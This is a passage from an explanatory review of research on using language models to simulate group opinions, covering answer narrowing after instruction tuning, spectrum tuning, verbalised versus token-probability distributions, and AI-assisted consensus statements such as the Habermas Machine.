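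They compared this with putting the same five examples in the prompt. Each score below is an average over five models that wrote out percentages. The scores use Santurkar and colleagues' measure, expressed as a percentage, where 100 is a perfect match. The Wellcome survey asked people around the world about science and health.

| Survey | Group named | No examples | Five in prompt | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
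| Wellcome | No | 82.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Wellcome | Yes | 84.0 | 79.1 | 87.4 |
| OpinionQA | No | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| OpinionQA | Yes | 83.4 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| World Values Survey | No | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| World Values Survey | Yes | 75.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 |

The regression improved the score in every row and beat the prompt in all but one. Examples in the prompt helped on all three surveys when the prompt named no group, but hurt on two of them when it named one.

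This result doesn't necessarily contradict Meister and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of examples. Kambhatla and colleagues drew theirs at random from training data that mixed all the questions and groups. A prompt about women might therefore show how Protestants answered a question on an unrelated topic. Such examples can still teach a model how widely people's answers usually spread, which would explain the gains when the prompt named no group. When the prompt does name a group, these examples are a distraction, and the model may even treat them as that group's views. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a test that better isolates the effect of past answers, using a prompt that shows one group's preferences without naming the group.

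The regression's record is a bit less impressive than it looks. On the World Values Survey, with no group named and most of the data available for fitting, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and method had exactly the same score, 80.3. Different models are very unlikely to match that closely by coincidence, so the regression had most likely stopped using their numbers and was predicting the same share for every option. If so, much of the improvement on that survey came from discarding the models' answers, which is better evidence that those answers were poor than that the regression works well.

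The regression also helps some groups and hurts others. On the Wellcome survey, again with most of the data, it raised the average score for Central America and Mexico from 74.1 to 84.9 and lowered Northern Europe's from 86.2 to 84.1.

### Two kinds of error

The two methods fix different mistakes. Suppose a group splits 70/30 on a question and the model predicts 95/5. The model picks the right majority but is too confident. If it is overconfident in the same way on most questions, a regression can learn this from a handful of them, and their group and topic hardly matter. This is why random examples were good enough for the regression.

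Now suppose the model predicts 30/70. Flattening can bring that to 50/50 at best. Getting to 70/30 requires information about the group, so the examples have to come from that group and be relevant to the question. Examples help most when the group's name suggests something false, as with Democrats and books, or when the model has less information about the group, which may be why they helped more for countries than for American parties. For a well-documented group on a much-discussed topic, the name may be enough.

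A user can both put the group's answers in the prompt and fit the regression, but can't safely use the same five answers for both. If the prompt already contains the group's answers to the questions used to fit the regression, the model will probably repeat them, as GPT-4.1 did with the windows. The regression would then have no errors to correct, no matter how overconfident the model is on other questions.

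## Why do models answer more narrowly than the groups they imitate?

When 60% of a group would say yes to a question, an instruction-tuned model imitating the group's members often says yes nearly every time. Because of this narrowing, GPT-4's token probabilities matched survey answers worse than a uniform guess did. Narrowing causes the largest errors on divisive questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that where people split about evenly between two actions, many models were off by close to 50 percentage points, the largest error possible with an even split. Much of the narrowing comes from instruction tuning, which also makes examples in a prompt less effective.

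*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples. Some examples bring out a skill the model already has, such as translating French or sorting film reviews. These tasks have one right answer, so the model can safely put nearly all its probability on it. Other examples contain information the model couldn't have had, such as how one particular person answered a survey, and have to override its expectations. The model then has to spread its probability over many answers and adjust it with each example. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability, and reproducing a group's opinions depends on it.

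They collected more than 90 tasks that require it, from over 40 sources, and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt layouts for each instruction-tuned model and counted only the best. Besides accuracy, they measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the real answer. The table shows how often instruction tuning made a clear difference.

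| Measure | Comparisons | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering, loss on multiple choice | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steering, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General skills, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The published counts in the first and last rows add up to one less than the total.) Two of the seven gains in steering accuracy were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do.

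Instruction tuning worsened loss more than accuracy. In one task, Gemma had to predict a person's answer to a World Values Survey question from some of their other answers. Tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical (geometric average) probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%. Loss rose so much because, when the tuned model was wrong, it had given the real answer almost no probability.

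Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which they did not test. Instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, it may include too many tasks with a single right answer, or it may fit models too closely to particular benchmarks. The log-odds formula for examples illustrates how much strong expectations could matter. With the same made-up values as before, a target pattern needs about 9 examples to reach 50% if it starts at 5%, but about 48 if it starts at 0.1%.

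### Which part of training narrows the answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested models on a task that involved no opinions. They asked models to pick an option at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. The average total variation distance of their answers from the requested probabilities was about 0.20 for three small base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. The comparison is a little unfair because the base models had three examples in the prompt and the tuned ones had none, but a large gap remained for Qwen2.5 when both versions got the same prompt.

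OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training, got worse at each stage. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training to imitate example dialogues, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extra training on code did not make Qwen2.5 worse, so further training alone doesn't explain the decline.

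Survey answers also narrow after instruction tuning. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models descriptions, about 60 words each, of real World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and had the models predict each person's answer. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ as much as the real ones. The base model Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the ratio was 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Later stages changed the ratio little.

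The loss was greater outside the five Western countries. The base model had a ratio of about 1.2 for both those five and the other seven, but the first stage of tuning reduced it to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest. Some answers may also have narrowed because models learn to give the socially acceptable one. A version fine-tuned on survey data predicted that all 1,544 respondents would answer "never justifiable" when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

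The base model's ratio of 1.22 isn't good either, since it means the simulated people differed from each other more than real people do. The model's average error was also larger than that of the tuned versions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave many more invalid answers in its survey experiments, and warns against reading much into those models' results.

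The training data seem to matter as much as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 by how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version first learned from worked solutions written by only two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's variety. The general assistant learned from broader sources and was 38% below the base model after the same stage, then lost another 23 points in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% of it. The comparison between the assistant and the reasoning model is imperfect because the assistant's training started from the reasoning model. Free text can also vary in ways that survey answers can't.

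### Some narrowing is ordinary statistics

Always making the best single guess removes variety, just as always guessing the more likely side of a biased coin leaves out the other side. Any method that predicts individuals from limited information has this problem. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the variance ratio, which compares the variance of predicted answers to that of real ones, was 0.67 to 0.85 for language models and 0.72 for a random forest, an ordinary statistical method. Removing safety training raised the ratio for one language model and lowered it for another.

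Ziaei's main tests always took the model's most probable answer, so this effect accounts for some of the lost spread. Ziaei calculated that a perfect guesser with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. The version fine-tuned on survey data kept only 11% for Nigeria, which suggests that it didn't use differences between Nigerians that the descriptions contained.

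### Training on many answers from one source

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, spectrum tuning, trains a base model on collections of outputs instead of single best answers:

1. Choose a source, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems, and write a short description of it.
2. Put the description first, followed by many outputs from that source in random order, each with its question if it has one. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
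3. Have the model predict the text, but count the loss only on the outputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because the model has nothing to predict it from.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to another source, going through the data only once.

Training on the first output teaches the model to spread its probability across possible answers, because the model has only the description to go on. If 70% of first outputs for a description are "yes", predicting "yes" with 70% probability gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting it with 99% probability gives 1.39. Training on each later output teaches the model to use the earlier outputs as examples.

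The next table shows how far each version's probabilities were from people's answers on datasets not used in training, with no examples in the prompts. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another way to compare distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Answers to match | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' opinions | Gemma | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
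| Countries' opinions | Qwen | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Countries' opinions | Llama | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Book preferences | Gemma | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Book preferences | Qwen | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.070 |
| Book preferences | Llama | 0.061 | 0.247 | 0.046 |

Across seven datasets and three models, spectrum-tuned models beat their base models in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Base models may lead instruction-tuned ones partly just because their answers are spread more evenly, as happened with the census questions.

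With examples in the prompt, spectrum tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons with base models, but raised accuracy in only 3 and lowered it in 2. It therefore improves the model's probabilities more than its guesses. It also makes the model easier to use, because without examples, spectrum-tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for base models. The table doesn't show this difference because it rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to total 100%.

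Sorensen and colleagues found that training on tasks with right answers, in the same format as the spectrum data, gave an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same amount of spectrum data. This fits the idea that too many single-answer tasks are part of the cause. When they started from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the base ones, the average divergence was just as low, so the narrowing is reversible. But reversing it loses some general ability, since spectrum-tuned models do about as well as base models on standard tests and worse than instruction-tuned ones.

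A small amount of survey data may be enough if the goal is only to restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that about 3,000 survey answers brought four models' typical diversity to within 10% of the human level on three surveys. Ziaei found the opposite: survey training cut the diversity ratio from 0.64 to 0.50 while raising accuracy by 8 points. The methods probably explain the conflict. Ziaei trained the model to prefer one person's answer over another's and then took its single most probable answer, which rewards accurate guesses over a realistic spread of answers.

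### What a model states and what it answers

Asking a model for percentages avoids much of the narrowing, but the percentages can differ from the model's own answers. *Speak vs. Know* compared the two in three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, prompted to answer as people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest token probability wasn't the one with the highest written percentage.

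The two distributions also differ greatly in how spread out they are. Entropy measures this spread, here on a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (an even split over all options). With no group named in the prompt, average entropy was 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities, compared with 0.77 for people. On a question with four options, an even split between two of them has an entropy of 0.5, and a split of roughly 94/6 has an entropy of 0.17. Token probabilities are therefore too narrow, and written percentages are slightly too flat. Neither was clearly better at picking people's most common answer, so the advantage of written percentages is mostly that their spread is closer to people's.

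Flat percentages can give a model a high alignment score for a country even when the model has little information about that country. OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages, again with no country named, matched the United States best of all 66 places, with an alignment score of 0.892, and Mongolia second best, with 0.888. But Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a uniform guess would score 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States. The model beat the uniform guess by 0.092 for the United States and by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

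*Speak vs. Know* proposes a mixture of the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{verbalised}}$$

Suppose the model writes 40/35/15/10 percent for four options, while its token probabilities are 5/90/5/0 percent. With a weight of *w* = 0.2 on the token probabilities, the mixture is 33/46/13/8. The second option leads, as it does in the token probabilities, but the other three together keep 54 percent. The fitting procedure keeps the mixture close to the written percentages and adds a penalty whenever the mixture's top option differs from the top token. The fitted weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.89 across six models and three datasets.

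On average, the mixture's top option agreed with the top token 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the written percentages. But its total variation distance from people's answers was also higher, at 0.338 compared with 0.288. *Speak vs. Know* subtracts the distance from the agreement, and the mixture usually gets the best score. This score treats agreement with the model's top token as a benefit. The mixture may be useful for predicting what a simulated respondent will answer, but it gives a worse estimate of what a group thinks. Its entropy was close to the human average (0.73 and 0.75), so it had about the right amount of spread, but often on the wrong options.

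Mongolia fell to tenth place with the mixture. This was predictable because concentrating a distribution usually moves it away from a nearly even one. As a check, *Speak vs. Know* compared the scores with models' knowledge of everyday culture in eleven countries, though Mongolia wasn't one of them. The mixture's scores tracked that knowledge better than the written percentages' scores did in 10 of 12 tests.

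### Does a model never give its stated favourite?

When a model's token probabilities and written percentages favour different options, *Speak vs. Know* says the model never outputs the option with the highest written percentage. This is true only if the model always chooses its most probable answer, as it does at a temperature of 0. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and at 1 the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. If the token probabilities are 55/45 and the written percentages favour the second option, the model will give that option 45% of the time at a temperature of 1.

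In practice, models often give second choices only rarely. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and a survey question, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. In 57 of them the answer was the same every time, and in 80 one answer made up more than 90% of the total. Even when all 50 answers are identical, though, another option could still have a probability of up to about 6%. Ziaei likewise found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of answers in one survey-trained model and 7.1% in another. But models differ. Llama-3.1-70B had an average entropy of 0.51 in *Speak vs. Know*, which allows for many second choices.

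Examples in the prompt didn't solve this problem. Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o twenty examples in the requested proportions, but the average distance between its answers and those proportions fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. For the 70/30 split, the distance stayed at 0.30, the same as if the model had given the likelier option every time. When they asked the model to write out the probabilities, the distance was 0.03. On survey questions, the model's written percentages were 0.22 away from the real answers, while the pooled answers of 100 personas were 0.46 away. Using personas that matched the real respondents didn't help.

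### Getting varied answers without retraining

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person rather than a single set of percentages. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls. This lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Nearly all of the improvement came from varying the order and wording.

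These answers are so narrow that almost any added variety would improve them, even pure noise. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), which is some evidence that the gain was more than noise. But the method made Qwen2.5-7B worse on questions with two options, raising its distance from 0.150 to 0.222.

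Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to a smaller, less accurate model. This raised the spread of answers from 0.51 to 0.62 of the human level, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. The smaller model was right only 39% of the time, so much of the added spread is probably error rather than real disagreement. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that pooling several models brought the distribution of likelihood judgments closer to people's, but it still matched them less closely than people match each other.

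### Reasoning and newer models

Reasoning before answering can make the narrowing worse. In a simulated survey about purchases, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that written reasoning seemed to commit a model to one justification, and it recommends direct answers when variety matters. The amount of reasoning may matter less. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* found no significant change with more reasoning effort, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center test in which simulated answers matched real respondents about equally well at low, medium and high effort. Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the effects of training. When Karouzos and colleagues turned it off in the Olmo 3 reasoning models, accuracy on hard tasks fell and variety stayed almost the same.

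Newer models differ a lot in how narrow they are. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 also came close to a requested 70/30 split, with 77/23, but when asked to choose evenly among five numbers, it gave one of them 46% of the time.

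More capable models still have this problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played thousands of participants in 15 social science studies. All three distorted the distribution of human answers more than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and in one study each gave identical answers within every experimental condition. Chiron, a version of the Qwen model trained on human behaviour, had an error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others.

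Claude Opus 5.5 does far better when it estimates percentages. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), its estimates and those of Claude Opus 5 were within a total variation distance of about 0.06 of the real answers of groups in European surveys. The input seems to have included the national result, which would make the task much easier than starting from a group's name. In 14% to 20% of the cases where groups really differed, the models gave exactly the national figure. Both answered in whole percentages, so rounding may have hidden some smaller differences.

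## Can opinions placed in the prompt produce a statement people agree on?

A council can use accurate percentages to see how residents would divide over dogs in the park, but it may want a rule that most of them could accept. To write one, the model needs a prompt containing the residents' own opinions on that question, which it combines into a single statement. This can be tested more directly than the percentages, because the same residents can read the statement and rate it.

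Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system for this around Chinchilla, a DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, sorted them into small groups and gave them political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The finished system worked like this:

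1. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla received the question and the group's opinions in one prompt and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate at a time, and predicted how much that person would agree.
4. A formula called a social welfare function combined the predictions into one score per candidate.
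5. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each person rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Bakker and colleagues first used prompts alone to get training data, and the supplement to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* gives the wording. The zero-shot prompt described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the opinions, and ended by introducing the view that the jury had reached "after a good debate". This is prompt programming much as Reynolds and McDonell described it, since the most likely continuation of such a report is a consensus statement. The few-shot prompt added three examples from the zero-shot prompt's best results, each with another group's question, opinions and statement.

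The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that people had rated as good quality. They trained the reward model on about 10,000 pairs of statements. In each pair, the same person had rated both statements and had clearly agreed with one more than the other.

### Average approval or the least satisfied person

The social welfare function determines what counts as the best statement for a group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of functions with one adjustable number:

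$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *u* is each person's predicted approval, *n* is the number of people, and *α* sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At *α* = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average (the utilitarian rule). As *α* grows, low scores weigh more, and in the limit only the least satisfied person counts (the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls). At *α* = 1, where the formula is undefined, the function is the geometric mean.

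Suppose three residents would give these ratings to two statements about the park. Statement A is "Dogs may run free everywhere", and statement B is "Dogs may run free before nine, inside a fenced area".

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog owner | 7 | 5 |
| Dog walker | 7 | 5 |
| Birdwatcher | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Geometric mean | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 5 |

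Maximising average approval selects A, while protecting the least satisfied person selects B. The choice switches at an *α* of about 0.5. Only B is a consensus in the sense that everyone accepts it, although two of the three residents prefer A.

In practice the rule made no reliable difference. When Bakker and colleagues had the system choose statements by the average, the geometric mean or the lowest predicted approval, none of the three rules did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only difference beyond chance was the opposite of the intended one, with statements chosen for average approval doing better for the least satisfied person. They suspect that the average rule already helps dissenters. It may also be that 16 statements written from the same prompt rarely differ as much as A and B do.

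### What the three examples added

Examples barely helped the large model. In a comparison with 224 participants, groups gave the few-shot statements a higher average rating than the zero-shot ones 51.4% of the time (95% interval 45% to 58%), which is no better than chance. They preferred the fine-tuned system to the few-shot prompt 79.9% of the time and to the zero-shot prompt 82.0% of the time. Even a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters beat the large model with examples in 75% of comparisons, though the smaller model's training data came from the large one.

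With the small model, however, the few-shot prompt beat the zero-shot prompt 72.5% of the time. Without examples, the small model could miss the task entirely. When asked about subsidising house prices, it wrote about public support for the prime minister. The large model had apparently located the task from the description of the jury alone, so the difference fits the view that examples help a model locate a task.

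One reason not to expect more from these examples is that they showed how other people had settled other questions, so they contained no information about the group that would judge the new statement. They also showed only successful statements, whereas the reward model was trained on pairs in which a person preferred one statement to another.

The comparison also favours the fine-tuned system because it picked the best of 16 candidates, while the prompted models had no selection step. The next table separates the two advantages, using only questions that divided the group at the start. A statement is "less divisive" if it divided the group less than the plain proposal (for example, "We should lower the speed limit on roads").

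| System | Statements less divisive | Rounds with a statement everyone accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot prompt | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning raised people's average agreement more than selection did, but it increased unanimity only when the researchers added selection. A few-shot prompt with the same selection step might have closed much of the gap, but that step would still need a good way to predict each person's approval, which three examples don't provide.

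The opinions in the prompt affected how much people agreed with the statements. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some people's opinions out, those people rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale. Their quality ratings hardly changed, so people weren't agreeing just because the statements were well phrased.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The new system still used fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, but it replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicted how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a ranked-choice voting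 rule picked the winner. Participants then ranked several winners, critiqued the top one, and ranked new statements that incorporated the critiques.

Rankings avoid a weakness of averages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay about the machine, points out that averaging assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it rewards exaggeration. In the park example, the birdwatcher could make the two averages equal by rating statement A at 1 instead of 2.

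In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator after some training and was promised a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length.

The critiques made a bigger difference. Groups preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might have preferred it because they had worked on it, so other groups wrote critiques and then compared statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher. Like Bakker's examples, critiques are extra text in the prompt, but they come from the people who will judge the result.

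Tessler and colleagues gave a good prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and more modern model than Chinchilla, but it performed worse than the fine-tuned Chinchilla. According to the essay, Gemini was weak at predicting what each participant would prefer, and the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so current models may have narrowed this gap.

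The machine's statements also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase in groups that only read each other's opinions, so the statements helped create some of the agreement and did more than summarise the group's existing views.

A ranked vote can still override a minority. Two of the three park residents rank A above B, so A wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the machine's voting rule for this reason and propose giving subgroups a veto in proportion to their size. One resident in three could block a statement by preferring more than two thirds of the alternatives to it. If the model wrote four statements and the birdwatcher preferred the other three to A, that would be 75% of them, enough to block A. The dog owner and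 the dog walker together could block B only by preferring more than a third of the statements to it, so they couldn't block it if A were the only one they liked better.

Chooi and colleagues found that common voting rules could select statements that a sizeable subgroup would block. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually didn't have this problem. But ChatGPT simulated all the preferences in that experiment, so the results don't show how real minorities would react.

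### Choosing a statement token by token

In the Habermas Machine, the vote comes after the model has written the candidates, so the model largely controls what people can choose from. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule to every token instead. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of step-by-step choices.)

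They give each person a separate prompt containing only that person's opinion, and use the model's probabilities under that prompt as a stand-in for the person's preferences. Suppose the statement so far is "Dogs may run free", and the three residents' prompts give "everywhere" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01. They give "before" 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. "Everywhere" has the higher average, but "before" has the higher minimum, so a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks "before". For a whole statement, the aim is

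$$\max_X \; \min_i \; \sum_t \log \pi_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *π* is the probability of the next token under person *i*'s prompt. Nobody can check every possible statement, so one version of the method, beam search, keeps the four best partial statements at each step and extends those.

Blair and Larson also prove a guarantee for choosing a statement by lottery. They set each statement's chance to maximise the product of everyone's expected benefit. If two residents value only A and one values only B, A gets a chance of two thirds and B one third. No subgroup could then do better for its members by controlling its proportional share of the lottery. The lottery is fair before the draw, but the town still ends up with a statement that somebody rejects. The guarantee also depends on the language model's probabilities being a good measure of what people want.

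Blair and Larson tested that assumption with 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words in a person's opinion and measured how probable the model found each statement as a paraphrase of that opinion. The more of the opinion the model had, the better these probabilities matched the order of the person's ratings, so longer opinions might help. Even with the full opinion, however, they call the correlation "still somewhat low". With predictions this rough, a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person can easily protect the wrong one.

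On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search produced statements with a perplexity of 2.87 for the worst-served person, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements. Lower perplexity is better. A score of 2.87 means that the model, given that person's prompt, assigned each token a typical probability of about 35%. This test favors beam search, because the search chose its tokens using the same model's probabilities.

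In another test, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and three models judged them. Lower is better in every column, and the last column gives the worst rank out of six that GPT-4.1 assigned on behalf of any participant.

| Method | Gemma's perplexity | Llama's perplexity | GPT-4.1's worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 samples | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
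| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search clearly beat the best of five samples only when the judge was the model that had guided the search. Taking the best of 50 samples was better on all three measures. No participants rated any of these statements.

Probable wording is evidently not always wording that people accept. In one published example, five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", and two said yes. Beam search had the best perplexity of any method on this question, but its statement begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts those two people.

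### Vague wording and missing minorities

People may agree with a statement because it's vague. Every resident could accept "Dogs may run free at suitable times" and still disagree about whether ten o'clock on a Saturday is suitable. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) hypothesizes that ambiguity makes it easier to agree on a policy by postponing the dispute to individual cases. It measures ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply the policy to those cases, which also detects wording that only sounds decisive. *Agora* (2026), a paper about teaching people to find consensus, scores specificity from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected details. "Suitable times" would probably score 1, and "before nine, inside a fenced area" would score 3.

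Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so by that standard the machine's statements weren't especially vague. But each was written for a group of about five, and the essay on the machine warns that optimising for approval in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements".

The evidence on whether the process favors the majority is mixed. Tessler and colleagues used numerical representations of the texts to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with each proposal. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply side with the majority. However, participants' own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority,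 and outside raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether the minority's view was included.

A statement can also mention a minority's reasons while rejecting its conclusion. In Bakker and colleagues' speed-limit example, one person wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel and pollutes the air, and another wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The statement called current limits appropriate and recommended teaching people about fuel efficiency and pollution.

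Sometimes the "consensus" is mostly one person's text. On house prices, the fine-tuned system copied one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about "a handout to the idle". The Habermas Machine's statements on Europe and on eating animals, which Blair and Larson reprint, are also near-copies of single opinions. This can be acceptable, since one person may have put the shared view best, and on Europe all five participants broadly wanted closer ties. But on house prices one participant opposed any subsidy, and the copied text contained no concession to that view.

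Larger groups seem to make the problem worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest, perhaps because rare opinions are easy to overlook among so many. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), such summaries also depend on the order of the opinions. Bakker and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the opinions for each candidate statement. Both findings concern summaries rather than statements that people could critique and revise, so they don't contradict the results from small groups.

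Some critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't treat consensus as the goal around which to organise a discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes a high approval rating harder to interpret, because the rating could come from people who agree with the statement or from people who accept it even though their own view lost.

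The risk is greatest when others see only the finished statement. In another example from Bakker and colleagues, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. The selected statement opposed a ban and received an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, but the only person who had wanted a ban somewhat disagreed with it. Publishing the four ratings with the statement would show that dissent.

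## Is a language model a summary of many people's views?

The Habermas Machine summarised opinions that a few people had just written, and those people could check the result. Many users treat a model's ordinary answers as a summary too, because the model learned from the writing of millions of people. They are partly right, since a model can reproduce many differences between groups that nobody deliberately taught it. But a model's answer doesn't come with the information a poll report gives about who was asked and how many people gave each answer.

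### Simulated voters

The best-known case for yes comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3 has many biases rather than one, and that a prompt can select among them. Their term for this is algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in real groups. They set four criteria for it:

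1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from people's.
2. Readers can infer the background described in the prompt from the answer.
3. The answer follows naturally from that background.
4. The answers as a whole show the same patterns as human data.

Researchers tested GPT-3 by creating one simulated respondent for each real participant in a survey, using a short first-person backstory. One backstory described a young, white, upper-class man who was conservative and a strong Republican. When prompted for four words that typically describe Democratic supporters, GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers then had 2,873 people judge such lists. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

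A second test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The backstories gave up to ten facts about each person, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom that person had voted for.

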